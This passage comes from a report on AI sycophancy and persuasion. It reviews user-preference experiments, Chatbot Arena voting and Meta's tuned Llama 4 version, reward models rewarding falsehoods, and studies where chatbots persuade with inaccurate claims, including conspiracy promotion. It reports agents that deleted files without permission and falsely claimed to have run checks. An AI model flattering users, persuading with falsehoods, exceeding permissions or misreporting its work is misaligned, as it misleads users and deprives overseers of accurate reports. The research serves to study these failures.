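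People who got feedback from the accuracy-first version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 9 for the default and 7 for the mildly agreeable version. But the final emails did not differ significantly in quality once the researchers allowed for the quality of the first drafts. An AI grader that didn't know which version people had used scored the drafts from 0 to 5. Scores rose by 0.34 points with the accuracy-first version, 0.29 with the default and 0.24 with the strongly agreeable one.

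The tasks may have been too easy to reveal differences between the versions, since 64% of participants described their English as advanced. But the tasks resemble a lot of everyday AI use. An assistant's accuracy can win users only if they notice its effects, and a complaint about headphones may turn out equally well whether the adviser is frank or flattering.

### A preferred level of agreement

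Together, the two experiments suggest that approval may rise as an assistant becomes more agreeable, up to about the level of today's default models, and then flatten or fall. Evidence for the rise comes from Naveed and Fain, and both experiments provide evidence for what happens beyond the default.

The personal-advice experiments fit this better than they might seem to, because both Ibrahim and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable chatbot only with less agreeable ones. Neither team tested whether people would prefer a chatbot more agreeable than the ones they already used.

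If the curve is right, competition for approval would not push companies towards either the accuracy-first version or the strongly agreeable one, which lost nearly all its accuracy under pressure and gained no detectable approval. Users may therefore be content with a level of agreement that makes the advice considerably less accurate.

The curve is based on three or four points from different tasks. An experiment would count against it if approval kept rising as the chatbot became more agreeable than the default, especially if people used it for months and were free to stop. OpenAI's test of HH, its flattering version of GPT-4o, is already some evidence of this, although HH also differed from the previous version in other ways. The curve would also be wrong if people liked a more accurate version as much as the default once it was equally pleasant to talk to.

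An average can also hide opposite preferences. If greater sycophancy made half of users 10 percentage points more likely to choose a chatbot again and the other half 10 points less likely, the average effect would be zero. A company could then gain by selling a more sycophantic assistant and a less sycophantic one, and the people most attracted to flattery would get more of it than the average suggests. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning after talking to the default chatbot, possibly because they had learned to allow for its flattery. That is mildly reassuring about these users' decisions, but it doesn't show which chatbot they prefer.

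### Tone or disagreement?

The accuracy-first version may have been unpopular because of its manner rather than its independence. Its instructions were to be respectful, but also to skip unnecessary praise, stop once it had made its point, push back directly and point out flawed assumptions unasked. The two agreeable versions were instructed to be warm and supportive. The versions therefore differed in praise, unrequested criticism and probably length, as well as in agreement. Longer answers tend to get higher ratings in the PRISM data, so brevity alone might have made the accuracy-first version less popular. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of agreement from that of tone.

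Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tried to separate them. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Half the versions adopted the participant's opinion, and half kept giving arguments on both sides. Within each pair, one version paid compliments and the other was neutral in tone. Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale:

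| Tone | Adopted the user's opinion | Gave both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with participants made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic but the complimentary one less authentic. Perhaps people accept praise or agreement alone but become suspicious when they get both. Participants also tended to trust a chatbot more when it seemed more authentic. Whatever the chatbot's tone, they felt less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws when it adopted their opinion.

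The balanced, neutral version is the closest of the four to Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first one. Adding compliments raised its score from 3.71 to 4.03, about the same as the neutral version that agreed with users. This hints that an independent adviser could avoid some of the penalty by being friendlier, but the gap is small enough to be chance. The standard errors also suggest that agreement had no significant effect within either tone; only the contrast between the two tones was significant (p = 0.033). Participants barely noticed the compliments, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for friendliness and similar qualities and the neutral ones 4.81. The study is about balance rather than accuracy, because people can't be factually wrong about whether they like self-driving cars.

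Other evidence suggests that tone matters less than substance. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments with imaginary disputes, a warm style made little difference to how people rated a reply. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the balance of arguments predicted people's decisions better than flattery did. They also found no sign that supportive arguments made people more receptive to opposing ones, as would be expected if flattery made criticism easier to accept. But that analysis was correlational and measured decisions, not whether people liked the chatbot.

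Tone probably explains part of the penalty, though we can't tell from these studies how much. A cleaner test would add a fifth version to Naveed and Fain's four, one that warmly praised the user but still stuck to a correct answer.

### When the user is wrong

People seem to like agreement much less when they want a fact. An early experiment, *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), gave 100 people three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Half used ordinary ChatGPT, and half used a sycophantic version designed to go along with their first answer. They had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could ignore it on the other two. In the ordinary group, 47 of 50 people used the chatbot and followed its answer every time, compared with 29 of 50 in the sycophantic group.

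Carro told half of each group the correct answer after every question. This made little difference in the sycophantic group, where 13 of the loyal users had been told the answers and 16 had not. Nearly all of those 16 still said that the chatbot was unreliable, and most gave its habit of agreeing as the reason. People can therefore notice sycophancy without being told the correct answers if it is obvious enough. It was very obvious here, because a quiz assistant that repeats the user's guess is useless. Subtler agreement mixed with real information, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's default, is much harder to detect.

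*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a similar distinction in three collections of human choices between AI answers, which are used to train models. People tended to favour answers that validated the user when the user's claim was correct, but this preference mostly disappeared when agreement was inappropriate. In two collections, the preferred answers were only slightly more likely than the rejected ones to contain inappropriate agreement, and in the third there was almost no difference.

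These choices could still produce a sycophantic model. If most users' claims in the training data are correct, raters will usually have good reason to reward agreement, and the model may learn to agree in general. It would then agree with mistaken users too, although the raters never asked for that. The default models' level of agreement would then partly be a side effect of training rather than a measure of what people want.

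### Two experiments that could separate the explanations

At MIT, Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo are running a project that varies verbal and numerical sycophancy separately. LaMontagne describes three stages: measuring both kinds in leading models, testing how far each shifts people's opinions, and finding out whether people make better or worse decisions as a result. The team is interested in economically important advice, where facts matter more than in conversations with a companion. The first stage seems to have produced results, since *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) cites a benchmark by Raux and others that covers both substance and tone. The later stages could show whether people reward the kind words, the changed answer or both.

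A trial led from Bocconi University in Milan addresses accuracy more directly. In *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026) planned to have 800 Americans answer multiple-choice questions, some on English and maths and others on common misperceptions about social groups. After each answer, participants see an AI's answer, which may be right or wrong and may agree or disagree with theirs, and rate it with up to five stars. Their ratings affect the kind of AI answers they get, which gives them a reason to rate honestly.

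Half the participants learn the correct answer before they rate the AI and half only afterwards. The results of such a design can be written as an equation, where "correct" and "agrees" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no:

rating = *a* + *b* × correct + *c* × agrees + *d* × correct × agrees

Here *c* is the reward for agreeing with a participant who is wrong. Before participants learn the answer, they can give this reward because an AI that agrees with them seems right. If *c* disappears once they learn that it was wrong, they were trying to reward accuracy but couldn't judge it, and easier checking would help accurate assistants win users. If *c* stays large, they like agreement for its own sake, and easier checking would help much less.

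The trial's registration, from May 2026, gives only preliminary evidence from a pilot study. Among participants who already knew the correct answer, ratings of wrong answers that agreed with them differed by at least 0.62 standard deviations from ratings of wrong answers that didn't. That is a large gap, but the registration doesn't report which kind of answer was rated higher. Caprini and colleagues also planned to measure how much people would pay for an AI that matched their own ratings, which would be stronger evidence of demand than star ratings.

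## Chatbot Arena: what blind votes between models reward

On Chatbot Arena, a free public website, millions of people question AI models and vote on the replies without knowing which ones are correct. Researchers launched the site in 2023, and it later became LMArena and is now called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier (2026)* describes the procedure. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names.

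By June 2026 Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes. AI companies advertise their places in its rankings. Voting is free and doesn't commit anyone to using the winner, so a vote is a weak form of adoption. But voters ask their own questions, and because the votes are blind, they can't favor a model for its famous name.

Familiarity can still affect blind votes. In March 2026 the site began turning some ordinary chats into blind comparisons partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, models had an advantage in these votes if a model from the same company had written the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for this.

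### From votes to scores

Counting each model's wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each AI model a score *R*. The chance that voters prefer model A to model B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

If A scores 1,470 and B scores 1,400, the exponent is −70/400, or −0.175, and A should win about 60% of the time. A computer finds the scores that best fit all the votes, so the ranking can include pairs of models that no voter has compared directly.

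A high score means voters tend to prefer a model's answers. They may do so because the answers are correct, clear, long or flattering, and the basic formula doesn't separate these reasons.

### Length and formatting

In August 2024 the site's organisers tried to explain why OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low, when people's experience of the models suggested otherwise. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features of style to the calculation: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. They measured the difference in length as a proportion:

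*z* = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

A 40-word answer against a 20-word one gives 0.33, while 520 words against 500 gives only 0.02. The new calculation estimates the strength of each model (β) and the value of each style feature (γ) together:

log-odds that A wins = β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub> + γ<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + γ<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub> + γ<sub>3</sub>*z*<sub>3</sub> + γ<sub>4</sub>*z*<sub>4</sub>

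Suppose one model always writes answers twice as long as another's and wins 55% of the votes between them. The ordinary method would put it 35 points ahead. If, in the rest of the data, answers twice as long also win 55% of the time regardless of which model writes them, style control attributes the whole lead to length and gives the two models equal scores.

With this correction, GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with the latest ChatGPT version of GPT-4o. Length had a much larger effect than formatting.

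Voters therefore tended to favour longer answers, as PRISM participants did. A longer answer may be better because it explains its reasoning, so this preference doesn't show that voters were rewarding padding. When the extra length does improve an answer, style control underrates the model. The organisers acknowledged this and hoped to run randomised trials, which could show some voters a long version of an answer and others a short one.

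Arena seems to have made style control the default for ordinary chat by August 2025. That month, it announced an exception for answers that use web search, where style had different effects.

### Enthusiasm and agreement

In 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emojis and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. An AI classifier sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. According to Arena, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked for insults. When the organisers corrected for tone and emojis as well as formatting, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped, and Claude 3.7 rose.

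This adjustment doesn't remove the effect of flattery. The classifier graded only enthusiasm and had instructions to ignore the user's messages. It could therefore label a cheerful correction "positive" and an unenthusiastic endorsement of a false claim "neutral".

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, by researchers at Meta, comes closer to measuring flattery because it grades how far each answer validates the user's claim and whether the claim deserved it. In 12,759 Arena comparisons, voters preferred the more agreeable answer 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8% of the time. The two answers were equally agreeable in the other 51.8%. When they differed, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time, roughly what a 60-point lead in Arena rating would produce.

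Across the study's three datasets, people mostly didn't reward undeserved agreement, but Arena voters did on some subjects. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer's win rate was 23.4 percentage points higher than its loss rate. For valid factual claims, the gap was 14.2 points. This fits the experiments in which people with personal problems preferred a chatbot that took their side.

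But participants in another of the datasets, who were recruited from five countries for a study of their differing values, slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to invalid moral claims (a gap of −2.3 points). The Arena figures also usually compare answers from different models. If the better models are also more agreeable, some of the apparent advantage of agreement comes from their other qualities.

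### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. In its launch announcement, quoted by Willison, Meta advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version". This version had reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

But Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation, and it wasn't the version the company had released. When the site added the released version, it came 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

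Before adding the released version, the site had published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental one. The Decoder (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" for human preference, and promised to update its policies. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules hadn't expressly forbidden customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name.

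A company could evidently gain about 30 places by tuning a model to please voters. Votes don't measure accuracy, so the rankings don't establish whether Meta gave any up. The experimental version dropped when the organisers corrected for enthusiasm and formatting, so these explain some of the gain. Better answers might also explain part of it.

### Testing in private

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from 2 million comparisons and 243 models. It found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased versions on the main leaderboard shortly before launching Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 versions between January and March 2025. Companies could publish the best score and withhold the rest. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere or its research laboratory, and Cohere's models compete on the site.

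Publishing only the best score exaggerates a model's quality even if every version is equally good. Suppose a company tests 27 identical versions, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead raises the expected win rate only from 50% to 53%, but it can move a model several places when many models have similar scores.

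Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting the same model twice. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can hide the lower score benefits from the noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

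The size of the advantage is less certain. Singh and colleagues say in one place that their simulation shows a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but in another they give about 50 points for 20 versions. Arena replied that these numbers depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. It also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every company, and that Arena had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models.

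In September 2025 the site nevertheless began marking the scores of models tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrived after their release. Since November 2025 it has also shown the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold.

New votes correct for luck, but if the 27 versions really differ, the one that voters like best will keep its advantage however many people vote. Arena argued that helping companies find their best models is good. This is true provided that voters can recognise the best model. If voters also reward length and enthusiasm, private testing lets a company select for those qualities.

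Companies can also learn from the prompts and votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data. In the researchers' own experiments, raising Arena's share of a model's training data from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made of Arena-style prompts, but brought limited gains elsewhere. An AI judge scored that test, so, as Arena pointed out, the result doesn't show how much human voters would have preferred the trained model.

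### What preference data teach a model

Votes can shape models more directly through reward models, programs that stand in for human raters when companies train assistants. In July 2026, Arena's *Product Changelog* announced a ranking produced by reward models built from millions of Arena votes.

An early study from Anthropic, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), tested which features of an answer predict people's choices in such data. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and used these labels to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen, other things being equal. No single feature changed an answer's chance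 of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues then ran a test using 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each, an AI wrote one persuasive paragraph supporting the misconception and another explaining why it was wrong. The researchers used the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant of the time, to score the persuasive paragraph against two kinds of correction.

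The reward model scored the falsehood above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", for 95% of the misconceptions. A one-line denial is a poor answer even when it is true, so this result is less alarming than it looks. The falsehood usually scored below a full explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time.

Five crowdworkers also compared each falsehood with the full explanation and were not allowed to look anything up. They tended to choose the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so their mistakes probably depended more on what they knew and how persuasive the text was than on wanting to be agreed with. Better fact-checking should help with such mistakes.

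Errors in a reward model can have large effects when a company optimises against it. Sharma and colleagues had a model instructed to deceive write 4,096 answers to each misconception, and kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers still supported the misconception. With an ideal judge that always picked a truthful answer if there was one, the figure was about 25%.

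Newer work disputes how much sycophancy comes from preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. The models first learned from general text and from example answers selected by their developers. After those stages, they already scored at least 92% as high on three sycophancy tests as they did after training on preferences. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

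One model, OLMo 3, agreed with users' opinions 79.6% of the time before preference training and 81.8% afterwards. This rose to 93.5% during a later stage that rewarded answers a program could verify. So training a model to answer checkable questions correctly doesn't necessarily make it less likely to agree with users on other questions.

These findings weaken the claim that users' tastes are the main cause of sycophancy, but they may not apply to every commercial model. The three open models are small, and companies use different data and weight preferences differently, as OpenAI did when it added thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training. The example answers may also reflect earlier judgments about what users like.

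### Whether the winners get their facts right

In July 2026, Arena compared votes with factual accuracy. It used AI to extract more than 2 million factual claims from about 170,000 pairs of answers and to check them against the web. In ordinary chat, 87% of the claims were true. Answers averaged five claims, so there were roughly two false claims for every three answers.

Arena found only a weak positive correlation between how much voters preferred a model and how factual it was, and called the two "largely orthogonal" (almost unrelated). Most of the top models lost points when factual accuracy counted for more. OpenAI's and xAI's models generally rose or held steady, Anthropic's and Google's fell or held steady, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Almost every company's models became more popular with voters over time, but only OpenAI's also became steadily more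 factual.

This is strong evidence that competing for votes doesn't automatically make models more truthful. But the share of true claims is a narrow measure of accuracy. A model can score well by making few claims, since Arena doesn't penalise it for declining to make any, while a long answer to a difficult question gives it more chances to be wrong. The measure also excludes anything that can't be checked on the web, including much of what makes an answer relevant or well reasoned.

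Arena lets visitors combine the two measures, with factual accuracy given 25% of the weight. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), this setting is optional and visitors have to open a menu of corrections to find it, so a company that wants to top the default ranking still has to win votes.

Researchers also disagree about how good individual votes are. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who created the site, reported in *Chatbot Arena* that its votes agreed well with those of expert raters. Surge AI later reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, voters preferred an answer that made up a line for Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI sells human evaluations, so it has a commercial reason to criticise free ones. But agreement with experts doesn't prove that the votes are accurate, because experts can also prefer longer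 answers or miss errors they don't check.

Arena's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with those of the ArenaHard benchmark, according to Singh and colleagues. This doesn't settle whether Arena's voters reward accuracy or persuasive and agreeable answers, because ArenaHard's AI judge also picks the answer it prefers instead of marking answers against a key.

*Why machines will still not rule the world (2026)* concludes that leaderboards like Arena measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions. That is a fair warning about small gaps in score, but large gaps probably reflect ability too. In September 2026, Arena scored Claude Fable 5 at 1,506 and Google's small Gemma 3 12B at 1,342. Under Arena's rating formula, Claude Fable 5 would win about 72% of votes between them, and style is unlikely to explain all of that lead.

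Voters had only a slight preference between models closer to the top. GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 1,475, so it should win about 46% of votes against Claude Fable 5 when their styles are similar. Arena listed its price at $0.21 per million tokens, compared with $40 for Claude Fable 5. Either the cheaper model is nearly as good for the questions people bring to the site, or voters can't see the difference in a single answer.

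### Experts, coders and agents

Harder questions should make differences in ability easier to see. In November 2025 Arena introduced a ranking based on the most specific and demanding 5.5% of its prompts, and Arena says this ranking separates models more sharply. Voters who write such prompts are probably better at judging the answers, but sharper separation alone doesn't prove that they are.

Rankings also change when voters can try the result. BestHub's *2026 AI Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 models held the top three places for general chat early in the year, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1,468. In the arena for building websites, Claude Opus 4.5 led by a wide margin with 1,510. Voters there can see whether a page works, though they may also reward one that looks good. BestHub is a minor website, but its report matches the survey in which Claude was much more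 popular among people who used AI for coding.

Other arenas compare models on tasks closer to people's work. *DSArena (2026)* describes Copilot Arena, which shows programmers competing code suggestions inside their editing software, and SciArena, which compares answers to questions about scientific literature. DSArena itself has people compare complete data analyses and reports, and it records why they voted as they did and whether the code ran.

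Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools), based on users' behaviour as well as their votes. It records whether users download the files an agent produces, express disapproval or have to correct the agent. A download is closer to adoption than a vote is, because it suggests the person intends to use the work.

In October, Arena added an index based on 90,000 agent sessions that tracks problems such as unauthorised actions and false reports of success. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't run. Someone who read only the final message could not spot the false claim, and might well prefer that agent to one that admitted it hadn't checked.

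## Political persuasion: when convincing answers are less accurate

A vote on Arena records which answer someone preferred, but not whether it changed their mind. In most experiments on political persuasion, researchers assign people a chatbot, pay them to discuss an issue such as immigration or taxes with it, and measure how far their opinions move. The participants don't choose the chatbot, and most of these experiments end before anyone could decide whether to use it again.

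People therefore won't necessarily choose a system that changes minds. Such a system can still sell without pleasing the people it persuades, because the customer may be someone else. A campaign that buys a chatbot to win over voters, for example, may care about accuracy only when false claims backfire.

### What made chatbots more persuasive

The largest study of the subject is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, the chatbots moved opinions by 9.4 points, measured against the final ratings of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

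To measure accuracy, the researchers extracted 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and had a version of GPT-4o with web access score each one from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did. On a sample of 198 messages, the model's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The table shows how several changes affected persuasion and the share of claims that were accurate, both in percentage points:

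| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies that a second model predicted would persuade (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on transcripts of persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling the March version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence | more persuasive | −16 |

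For the method in the first row, the researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one this model scored highest. This made a small open model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a campaign would not need a leading company's best model.

Across all models, telling the chatbot to use facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Telling it to appeal to the participant's moral values worked less well than the basic instruction to persuade. Giving it personal information about the participant, so that it could tailor its messages, added only 0.43 points.

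Training a model with ten times as much computing power made it an estimated 1.59 points more persuasive. Among open models that had received the same later training, the larger ones were also more accurate. Training on persuasive transcripts improved accuracy too, although its effect on persuasion may have been due to chance. Persuasion and accuracy therefore don't always conflict, but the methods that increased persuasion most also reduced accuracy.

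### More claims and more errors

The methods that increased persuasion most also tended to make the chatbots state more factual claims. The March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 factual claims per conversation when told to use evidence, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the instructions that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

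They also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions. Such a chatbot moved opinions by 15.9 points. It made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, while the average chatbot made 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. Multiplying these figures gives a rough idea of what a listener hears:

- Most persuasive chatbot: about 15.8 accurate claims and 6.8 inaccurate ones
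- Average chatbot: about 4.7 accurate claims and 0.9 inaccurate ones

The more persuasive chatbot gives the listener over three times as many true claims and over seven times as many false ones. Making more claims probably helps a chatbot persuade more people but also leads to more mistakes. The chatbot may use the best-known evidence first and then turn to facts it recalls less reliably, although the study didn't test this.

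The evidence doesn't support the idea that chatbots are more persuasive when they invent claims to suit their argument. Telling one large open model to fabricate information didn't make it significantly more persuasive (the estimate was 0.73 points lower), though this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. Across the whole study, too, chatbots that made more false claims were no more persuasive than others that made the same total number of claims.

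If each claim adds 0.30 points whether or not it is true, removing 6.8 false claims would take about 2 points off the most persuasive chatbot's 15.9. This estimate is rough because the 0.30 figure is an association and may not hold for so many claims. The loss would be smaller if the chatbot could replace the false claims with true ones.

Later work by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) supports the idea that quantity matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, they compared AI models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters who had researched the issues and could earn cash prizes. The AI was 4.6 points more persuasive than them. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, its claims fell from about 37 per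 conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Listeners were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned a lot from false claims, just as they did from true ones. A campaign would therefore have little reason to fear that most listeners would notice its chatbot's mistakes during the conversation.

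*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a philosophical paper, argues that such systems would give people less reason to trust beliefs they form through argument. If a machine can argue convincingly for anything, finding its argument convincing is weak evidence that its conclusion is true.

### Facts can change minds

These findings do not mean that persuasion requires falsehood. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers discussed a conspiracy theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to each person's own reasons with evidence. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. Psychologists had reason to expect otherwise, since conspiracy beliefs may meet psychological needs and people may ignore evidence against them. According to the study's data record, the effect also appeared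 among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and belief in unrelated conspiracy theories fell too.

The conversations seem to have reduced belief mainly by presenting facts. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of them with 1,297 people. They still reduced belief when the AI said openly that it wanted to change people's minds, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. They had no effect when the researchers told the AI to persuade without counterevidence. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the method worked even when participants thought they were talking to a person, so it doesn't depend on special trust in AI.

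Facts may also persuade more when they come up in conversation. In the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, researchers tested 789 Americans who held conspiratorial views about it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports that those who discussed their views with an AI ended up believing them less than those who read a fact sheet or talked to an AI about something else. An AI can address the particular detail that bothers someone, which a fact sheet may not cover. Pennycook similarly told MIT Sloan that evidence matters more than researchers had thought if it relates to what people actually believe.

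These experiments show that people respond to evidence. They don't show whether people would respond less to false evidence presented in the same way.

### The same method in reverse

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, tested this with 2,724 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as one about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and rated how likely it was to be true from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then argued either for or against it. The researchers used a version with its safeguards removed, the standard version, and the standard version with an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. An AI fact-checker scored the claims from 0 to 100:

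| Version | Change in belief: arguing for | Change in belief: arguing against | Accuracy: arguing for | Accuracy: arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| Accurate claims only | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90 | 91 |

In the first two versions, the AI was about as persuasive arguing for a conspiracy as against it, although its claims were less accurate when it argued for one. OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference. At least in the first experiment, though, large shifts were more common when the AI argued against a conspiracy. Of the people who heard that case, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for one.

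Instructing the AI to be accurate reduced its persuasive effect by about 60% when it argued for a conspiracy theory, but by only about 13% when it argued against one. The smaller reduction could be due to chance. An adviser with a good case therefore seems to lose little persuasiveness by sticking to the truth. Political issues probably fall in between, since both sides of a debate about taxes, for example, usually have some good evidence.

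Part of the 60% came from the AI not promoting a conspiracy in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In some of these, it began as instructed but reversed its position as it listed accurate facts. The instruction also weakened the AI's arguments in the other 85%, where the AI's effect was about two thirds smaller than the standard version's.

But the AI could still mislead with accurate claims by selecting suspicious-sounding facts and leaving out the context that explained them. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy rose by 8 to 13 points, depending on the version. All the accuracy figures in this area share this weakness, because a fact-checker who scores claims one at a time can miss a false overall impression.

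### People liked the AI that misled them

Participants preferred the AI that argued for the conspiracy. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the AI that argued against the conspiracy. They also found it more informative and collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more, by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.37. They saw both AIs as about equally unbiased. Results were similar with the standard version of GPT-4o.

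These results don't necessarily mean that people like falsehood. Participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, so the AI that argued for those theories was also being agreeable. Its arguments may have seemed more interesting too, because fewer people had heard the case for an obscure theory than the official account. The difference in trust was small, and trusting AI in general is not the same as choosing one assistant over another.

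After participants gave these ratings, the researchers told those in the conspiracy group that the AI had misled them. A second AI then corrected the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this reduced belief by 17.7 points, leaving it about 6 points below where it had started. A quick correction can evidently reverse the effect, but most people who hear a false claim from a chatbot don't have it corrected a few minutes later. The researchers also didn't measure trust again after the correction, so we don't know whether participants would have avoided the AI once they knew it had misled them.

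In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, discussed some of them with an AI, and could then change their answers. One AI always argued for the right answer and another always argued for a wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate AI 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the accurate AI 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive.

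In the first experiment, where everyone got feedback, participants also rated how likely they would be to follow the AI's advice in a real situation. The inaccurate AI scored 2.5 out of 7 and the accurate one 4.1, and people found the inaccurate one less likeable. So an adviser that makes errors can lose future users if people find out about them. The results for confident human advisers were very similar. But participants couldn't switch to another AI, and few political arguments can be checked against a set of correct answers.

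The same study suggests that an answer can be both agreeable and persuasive. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with the persuaders' success.

### Whether persuasion brings users back

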